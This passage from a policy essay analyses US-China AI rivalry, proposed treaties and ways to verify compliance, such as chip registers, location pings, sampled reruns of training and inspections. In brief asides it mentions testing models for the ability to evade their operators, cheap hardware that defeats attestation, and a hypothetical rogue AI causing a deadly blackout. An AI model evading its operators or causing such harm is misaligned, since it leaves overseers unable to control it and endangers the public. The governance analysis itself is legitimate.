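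Chinese companies had also been using better chips by renting time on them in data centers outside China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. CNA reports that exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

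The timing was especially awkward because the two countries had reached a trade truce in 2025. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* reports that the Trump administration had agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals. American officials complain that the minerals are arriving too slowly. The truce expires on January 10, 2027. The last such quarrel escalated quickly. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later Beijing imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals required for many electronic products. Both sides then shelved their measures.

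The controls could help or harm safety. If they widen the American lead, American developers have more time for precautions. But they also push China to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreigners to count. Over time, this may deprive AI inspectors of one of the few things they could track.

### Copying and mutual bans

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. By July 2026, American officials had taken up the accusation. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the State Department had told its embassies to publicize the dangers of Chinese models, and that two House committees were investigating them. Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, alleging security flaws that let the United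 States monitor users.

If models are easy to copy, a lead is worth less. A company that spends six months on tests may find that a rival has caught up by copying its previous model, so the company has a reason to test less. The accusation of copying also makes safety cooperation look risky, because some knowledge of how to test for a dangerous capability helps a developer build it.

The quarrel is unexpectedly giving each government the power to hold back a frontier model, which both would need to carry out a joint limit. Each wants that power mainly to keep its models from the other. In June the United States used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew one of them from the public until the government lifted the order on it. MacCarthy writes that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to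 approved users.

### Officials with expertise and officials with authority

Even if both governments wanted to negotiate, they might not know whom to send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but companies submit to its tests voluntarily and it can't stop a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged but did not require developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, mostly to test its hacking ability. In China, many agencies help make AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

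Politics has widened the gap. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, has argued publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department over chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably made safety talks less likely, because Beijing sees an internal fight and doesn't "really know who they can talk to". This problem is easier to fix than distrust, but it matters for any serious agreement because a government can't promise much about its developers' models if it can't examine them.

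### Keeping the lead and negotiating later

People who want the United States to put staying ahead first have a reasonable case. A developer with a long lead has room to be careful, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows, and a government with a long lead can negotiate from a stronger position. Some would strengthen that position by working with allies. On November 15 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that the signatories, all participants in Pax Silica, promise to act together against economic coercion and the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

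The declaration protects a lead over China, but VOA's account of it includes no requirement that those in the lead use it carefully. This is the strategy's main weakness as a way to stop competition from lowering safety standards. An American company deciding whether to delay a model looks first at its American rivals, which may be weeks behind, and keeping chips from China does not ease that pressure. Washington could use a national lead to impose strict rules on all American developers, and would lose less by doing so than if China were close behind. Yet the Trump administration has mostly treated regulation as a threat to the lead. If policymakers take each gain as further evidence that restraint would waste the lead, they may never reach the point of negotiating.

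Deterrence is a different way to postpone a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival seek lasting dominance through AI, and that a threatened state would sabotage the rival's project first, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, striking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think states could keep the peace by making the threat credible and understood.

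A threat of sabotage does give states a reason not to race. But it applies only to a state that gets too far ahead, so a country could stay below that threshold while its developers neglected safety. The threat also works only if states can tell how far a rival has come. Nuclear deterrence relies on an attack that everyone would notice, but a training run that crosses a capability threshold looks much like the one before it. States that fear sabotage will hide or scatter their data centers, which makes later inspections harder. An accidental attack by an AI agent could also look like the first stage of sabotage, so a world that relied on this kind of deterrence would need an incident channel even more.

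### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably not possible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate its own developers because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two countries would then show each other how they test for dangers, such as a model's ability to design new pathogens or evade its operators. Each side has something to offer because American researchers have worked longer on the safety of frontier models, while Chinese regulators have more practice in registering and testing AI services.

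Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He admits that safety and capability can be hard to separate, and where technical details were too risky to share, he would discuss general approaches instead. He would not take Chinese officials at their word, but he thinks that a long conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, and that without any information leaders will assume the worst.

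Sheehan's exchanges could reduce the pressure to lower safety standards. They are meant to give each side confidence that the other will cooperate, which an assurance game requires. Shared methods could also make safety testing faster. If better tests took days instead of months, a developer would gain little by skipping them.

Sheehan's approach, parallel safety, does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where even good talks might only show each side that it can safely cheat. It also requires each country to have domestic rules it can show the other, and the United States has few at the federal level. Sheehan says the approach "might well prove insufficient".

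MacCarthy proposes a stricter version. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and approved auditors would test every model against them before release. Services that distribute models in the United States could host Chinese open models only if the models passed. Access to the American market would have some value for Chinese developers, since by MacCarthy's account many American companies already use their models. The requirement would not cover models that a developer uses only in-house, and China might suspect that the tests were meant to protect American companies.

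### A negotiated limit

Only a limit that both countries accept and can check would directly remove the disadvantage a country faces when it alone is careful. For example, each could agree to hold back its most capable models until they pass the same tests. Trump's joint guardrails could become such a limit, though he has not publicly committed to one. MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early even for shared norms, and want the two countries to restore some trust by gradually exchanging information before they set any red lines.

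The terms of an agreement are as difficult as its timing. McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about how ambitious the talks should be, but all would keep chip controls out of them. Sheehan argues that safety takes sustained effort, which a government won't make if it agreed half-heartedly in order to get chips. He is probably right about the quality of research inside a laboratory, which a treaty can't secure. He is less convincing about things that outsiders can observe. Lithuania closed a nuclear reactor that most voters wanted to keep, in exchange for European Union money and membership. Halting a training run may be more like closing a reactor than like doing good research, in that outsiders could observe whether it had happened.

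If the United States won't negotiate over chips, it has to offer something else. Japan accepted the bank capital rules only after it had won a concession on share gains, and France joined the nuclear suppliers after Kissinger had exempted existing contracts. China would want at least as much for agreeing to a limit that keeps it in second place. It might accept a limit on dangerous capabilities that applied equally to both countries and did not stop it from catching up below that limit, but many Americans would object to letting it catch up.

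### What happened to New START

Rivals have accepted strict limits and checked each other's compliance. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and they exchanged data and thousands of notifications about where their missiles and bombers were. The inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, though relations had become very bad.

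The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limits for the first time in decades.

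Trump wants China to join the next nuclear arms agreement. He raised three-way arms control with Xi in September, and the two met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. KJZZ reports that the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. China has long refused to join such limits because its arsenal, though growing fast, is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has the same reason to resist a limit on AI that would hold it at its present position.

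New START shows that verification can work between governments that distrust each other, as long as both still want the agreement. Inspectors could report a violation, but they could not keep Russia in the treaty. Missile arsenals also change slowly, so when inspections stopped, each side still had a good idea of what the other owned, and satellites could track much of what changed later. But in three years without AI inspections, a country could train several new generations of models.

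## Proposals for binding limits, and how compliance could be checked

In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

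The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian drug research centers, and its weapons program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the program's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had given up its own program. The United States had given it up, but could not prove this to them without inspections.

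In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have made countries declare their main biological laboratories and accept visits from inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose biodefense work and drug companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

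The American objections had some merit. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a biological weapon, and a few cells can multiply into a large stock within days, so inspectors can't account for a laboratory's germs as the IAEA accounts for a plant's nuclear material. AI falls somewhere between the two in how easily inspectors could check compliance. They could count chips much as they count nuclear fuel assemblies, but an improved training method or a skipped safety test is about as easy to hide as work on germs.

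### Three designs

Proposals for binding rules on AI differ in whom they bind, what they limit and what happens to a cheat.

| Design | Who is bound | Limit | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Countries, which regulate their own developers | Minimum standards for civilian AI | Loss of trade and chips |
| Audited limits | The United States and China | Restrictions on how frontier models are developed and deployed | The rival stops holding back |
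| Halt | Every country, under US and Chinese leadership | A cap on training, and a ban on some research | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |

The first design, from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), is an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that a country's rules met the common minimum and that its regulators enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The system would not cover AI built for armies and intelligence services.

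Countries usually prefer to leave the cost of punishing cheats to others. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. They draw on aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with poor controls on money laundering. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on such a list were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it honestly, and competition seems to weaken enforcement first.

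The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can't tell by inspecting a container of shoes which AI model planned the factory's production, and nearly every exporter may soon use AI somewhere in its business. A narrower version would cover only AI services. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members jointly demand safety tests and independent audits from any developer that wants to sell to them. Such a group could start without the United States or China, though its rules again wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally.

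Martin and Kelly propose the second design, auditable limits for the two leading powers. If they are right that mutual restraint is rational for each country, losing the other's restraint would itself be a penalty for cheating, but only if the other country noticed in time.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted the third proposal. It would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start well below the current frontier. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

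An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues want the rest of the world to join because they think a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, though they would not have to enforce it themselves.

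A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" for this reason. Trump would first have to submit the treaty to the Senate. By the count in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats, so even if they all voted in favor, 11 Republicans would have to join them. The obstacle is smaller than Harris suggests, because some binding deals are not treaties under US law. Congress needed only ordinary majorities to approve the 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile numbers, and the Basel Accord needed no Senate vote.

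Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also suggest that a country could start with domestic limits and later expand them into an international agreement. They argue that limits on American companies would slow China too, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That is probably true while Chinese companies depend on copying, but less so as they improve.

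### From chips to inspectors

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips:

seconds = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second).

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when it trains a model at low precision. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take about four months on 10,000 chips and about 200 years on 16. Most verification schemes start with chips because training at this scale requires so many of them.

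| Method | What it would reveal | Secret it might expose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who owns how much computing power | Military and commercial capacity | Export licenses exist; a world register is only proposed |
| Locating data centers | Large sites, and chips that have moved | Military sites | Satellites exist; chip location is in early commercial use |
| Reporting training runs | Size and timing of declared runs | Product plans | Exists in EU law; only proposed between rivals |
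| Checking samples of work | Whether chips did what their owner declared | Code, data and model weights | Research prototypes |
| Inspectors | Security, tests and working practices | Model designs and methods | In trial inside companies; only proposed between states |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and skipped tests | Anything an employee knows | Legal protection exists in some places |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and intentions | The watcher's own sources | Exists |

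Counting new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Trager and colleagues suggest a register in which every AI chip has a unique number and a known owner.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. About 3,200 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. The chips would cost about $100 million and draw 4 or 5 megawatts, no more than an ordinary data center. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips, through methods such as sales records, power consumption and surprise inspections.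 They reason that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

The largest data centers are easy to find. One with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts of power, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. For smaller sites, a trusted server could help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, and in practice closer, because signals move more slowly through optical fiber. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built such software, which customers can choose to install. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia that July about whether its chips contained tracking features or back doors, which the company denied. China would be unlikely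 to accept location checks under American control, so a treaty might need servers that both sides had inspected.

Another way to check compliance is to require large training runs to be declared. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of it becoming clear that it will. A declaration can be false, but inspectors can compare it with what they find. Requiring declarations also makes hiding a large run an offense in itself, so an accuser has to show only that a country hid one, not what it was for.

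Inspectors would then have to check whether the declarations were true. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes a method:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks some fingerprints at random and asks for the matching parts of the record.
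4. The inspector reruns those parts and checks that they produce the same weights.

If a share f of the record is false and the inspector checks k random parts, the chance of finding at least one false part is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the record is false, 22 checks give a 90% chance of catching it, but if only a hundredth is false, it takes about 230. Rerunning the work exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen on a computer that both sides trust and that reveals only the result. Nobody seems to have built one that rival governments would accept. Nvidia's recent chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, but in October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could defeat such proofs. An owner who wanted to cheat would have the physical access and the time to do this.

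For this reason Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors can also ask about things no sensor can detect, such as why a team stopped a test halfway. One way to protect secrets is the "managed access" allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which the inspected country may cover equipment or switch off screens if it finds another way to settle the inspectors' doubts. In AI, the nearest thing to a trial is METR's work inside Anthropic, which is a willing host but still keeps the design of its models out of view.

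People who work on a secret project may report it, as Pasechnik did. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. California already protects employees who report dangers, and Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties in Congress might support national protection. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would probably risk prison or worse, so China would learn more about American laboratories this way than the United States would learn about Chinese ones.

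Spies will look for secret projects whether or not there is an agreement. Since 1972, arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have included promises not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation, and an AI agreement could include a similar promise. But a government that uses intelligence to accuse a rival may have to reveal how it got that intelligence. Spying on AI laboratories is also hard to distinguish from stealing their models, and Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing models.

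Each method of checking compliance has gaps, so researchers recommend using several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI with six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people. If the methods were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. An undeclared site would defeat several of them at once, so the true figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of this technology. A study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argues that states' ability to reach an agreement may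 depend on whether they can verify it.

Verification technology was still not ready in 2026. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States develop it faster, even if the country never decides to slow AI down. Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard expect a disaster to force governments to act. Jeremie imagines a rogue AI cutting power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million, after which Trump and Xi agree to stop. Trump would then need to verify that China had stopped, but "today we do not have the verification technology" for that, Jeremie told Shapira. Nobody can build trusted hardware in the week after a catastrophe, which is a good reason to fund it now, whether or not a treaty looks likely.

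### Efficiency, scattered training and open models

Inspectors can infer less from a chip count each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Their proposed treaty would ban that training run today, but by then an equally capable model could be trained below the monitoring threshold. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest they would allow outside monitored sites, would need two years to train such a model today and about a week then.

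Progress can also come in jumps. By one cited estimate, the invention of the transformer alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. A government would get little warning of another such discovery.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself, which is the most controversial part of their draft. They call bans on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the cap effective. This part is also the closest to biology in how hard it would be to inspect, because a new algorithm, unlike a data center, can be an idea in someone's notebook. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. A less drastic answer is to lower the threshold every year, but that would bring more and more universities and small companies under inspection,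 and eventually home computers.

Developers can also scatter a training run across many sites. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100 chips, using eight-chip machines in five countries. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Their limit of 16 chips would not by itself have prevented such a run if the machines had been in separate buildings. A frontier model would need hundreds or thousands of times as much computing, and coordinating that many scattered machines over ordinary internet connections is slow and produces a lot of detectable traffic. For now, scattering is more useful for secretly training a medium-sized model than a leading one.

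Openly released models undermine a training limit more directly. DeepSeek reported in 2025 spending about $294,000 to turn its base model into R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, compared with about $6 million for the base model. Anyone who starts from downloaded weights skips the expensive stage. A treaty would have to settle whether the operations already used to train the base model count toward the limit. Counting them would put a student who adjusts a large open model on a single machine in breach of the treaty, while excluding them would let a developer keep improving such a model in steps that each stay under the limit. A training limit therefore works best if states agree on it before someone openly releases a model that is dangerous whoever uses it.

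### Checking the quality of safety work

Leveling-down gradually lowers the quality of safety work, which is much harder to verify than the size of a training run. Inspectors can establish that a developer used 20,000 chips for three months, waited 60 days before release, or ran a certain test, but they can't easily tell whether the testers tried hard to make the model misbehave or whether a manager ignored what they found.

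One reason is that experts haven't agreed on what good safety work is. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that progress had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear during development, before release. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims to help establish good practice that might later become formal standards, and says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A treaty that required "adequate testing" would leave each country to decide what was adequate, much as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does for reactors.

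Several developers would rather limit capability than computing power. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. To compare models, it would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gives to the actual next word, averaged geometrically over the whole text. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance on average has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower.

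An outside tester could check this by running the model on text the developer had never seen. But the number doesn't measure how well the developer monitors the model, which is the half of OpenAI's rule that concerns safety. Amodei's proposals have a similar gap. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, the security executive Pankit Desai points out that Amodei admits the measures for blocking models by capability are still in development, and that no one can enforce such a limit until those measures exist.

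A limit on computing power may still help indirectly, because it caps how far ahead a reckless developer can get and so leaves less to gain from neglecting safety. But two companies with identical models just under the cap could still race to release first by skipping tests, and they would break no rule by doing so. A compulsory waiting period before release would remove most of the advantage of skipping tests. It is nearly as easy to check as a chip count, though it can't ensure that developers use the time well.

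California requires companies to publish safety plans, so inspectors can compare a company's conduct with its plan. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that the state's law also gives public bodies power to check the companies' claims. An international version could have evaluators do this checking, though governments would still have to agree on a plan's minimum contents.

### Penalties, rewards and the right to leave

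Good inspections will not deter a cheat that expects only criticism. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, even after allowing for the chance of not being caught. The three designs rely on very different penalties, and each penalty works better on some countries than on others.

Losing access to advanced chips would hurt nearly every country except the few that can make them. Cutting off supply takes effect gradually, because chips already delivered keep working, and it becomes less effective against China as Chinese factories improve. Losing export markets hurts trading nations most. If China or the United States imposed this penalty on the other, both would suffer, and their last dispute over chips and rare earths ended in a truce.

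MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest. If sanctions failed, Article XII would acknowledge members' right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This threat might be credible against a small country, but it seems barely believable against the United States or China, the two countries at the center of the agreement, because both are nuclear powers. For them, the realistic penalty is that the other side starts training again. An attack based on a mistaken suspicion could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

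Rewards may do more to bring in countries that have no frontier developer. Trager and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI technology, through the organization they propose or a separate one, and offering poorer countries a monitoring service so that they could join cheaply. A Lawfare article adds that an American plan for shared prosperity would compete with China's offers to developing countries and so also serve American security. A country that gets its chips and models through the agreement would risk losing that access if it became a haven for careless developers.

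India's 1974 nuclear test, which relied on a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, shows the risk of this kind of bargain. AI may be easier to share safely, at least through the cloud, because a provider can cut off a country's access to a model running in a monitored data center. Nobody can take back a reactor or a file of weights once a country has it.

Treaties usually let members leave. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both allow a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A country leaving an AI treaty could move much faster. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, and in 90 days it could complete a run nearly 800 times that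 limit. Three months' notice would therefore give the other members almost no time to respond. An AI agreement would need a longer notice period, inspection of chips until the notice period ended, or a stock of chips kept switched off.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, anyone who broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let chips remain because so many people use AI. Their plan depends on violations being detected quickly and on governments being willing to act.

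### Whether cheating would pay

The Soviet germ program did not win the Cold War, but a secret lead in AI might be worth much more. A long halt would make cheating more rewarding, because a single secret project could extend its lead for years while everyone else stood still, whereas in a race a cheat gains only a few months on rivals who are also advancing. More ambitious limits therefore increase the gain from cheating and require better verification.

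Supporters of a halt answer that anyone who cheated would face the same danger of losing control as everyone else, and that a project large enough to matter is hard to hide. The first argument is persuasive only to governments that already believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that American and Chinese leaders were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The second is true of today's methods, but hiding such a project will get easier as efficiency improves. Scher and colleagues also say that leaders who suspect a covert project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

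Smaller limits require less trust. A country that secretly broke a 60-day waiting period would gain two months at most, so a modest chance of detection and a modest penalty might be enough to deter it. That is a reason to start with rules that governments can already check and tighten them as the tools improve. Scher and colleagues themselves propose such stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. They worry that waiting lets chips spread and secret facilities appear, and they are right that some options will be lost. But if governments signed a halt before they could verify it, they would repeat the mistake of 1972 with a technology from which a cheater may gain far more.

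### Concentrated power and lost time

A system that tracks every large group of chips, approves training runs and interviews researchers would give the people who run it unusual power. A government could use it to watch its critics or to protect favored companies from competition. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would also decide, at least at first, what the rest of the world may build. One of the five tests Fist and colleagues set for any policy is that it should avoid creating new mechanisms that are likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

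Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but much weaker if it is decades away, because the monitoring would start immediately. How much power the monitors get also depends on the design. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack have the international body judge countries' regulatory systems, so its staff need not enter every laboratory. The full proposal also gives countries without frontier developers seats on the board. Narrow powers and published decisions would help too, though the industry and the two governments are secretive and would resist publishing much.

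Delaying AI also delays the cures it could bring, which most harms patients who can't wait. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and could last for decades. They would lift it only after researchers had spent years building a record of solving alignment problems. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

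Whether a long delay would save more lives than it loses depends on how many lives faster AI would save each year and how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. Nobody knows either number. Suppose that faster AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to ten million more deaths. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million people alive today, on average. If it reduced the chance by a tenth of a point, it would save only eight million and do more harm than good, at least for anyone who doesn't count future generations. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. The main question is whether researchers would use the extra years to make AI safer, or whether a halt in training would also stop them from learning how the next models fail. A short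 wait before each release would delay AI's benefits far less than a halt would, so less would be lost if the danger turned out to be small.
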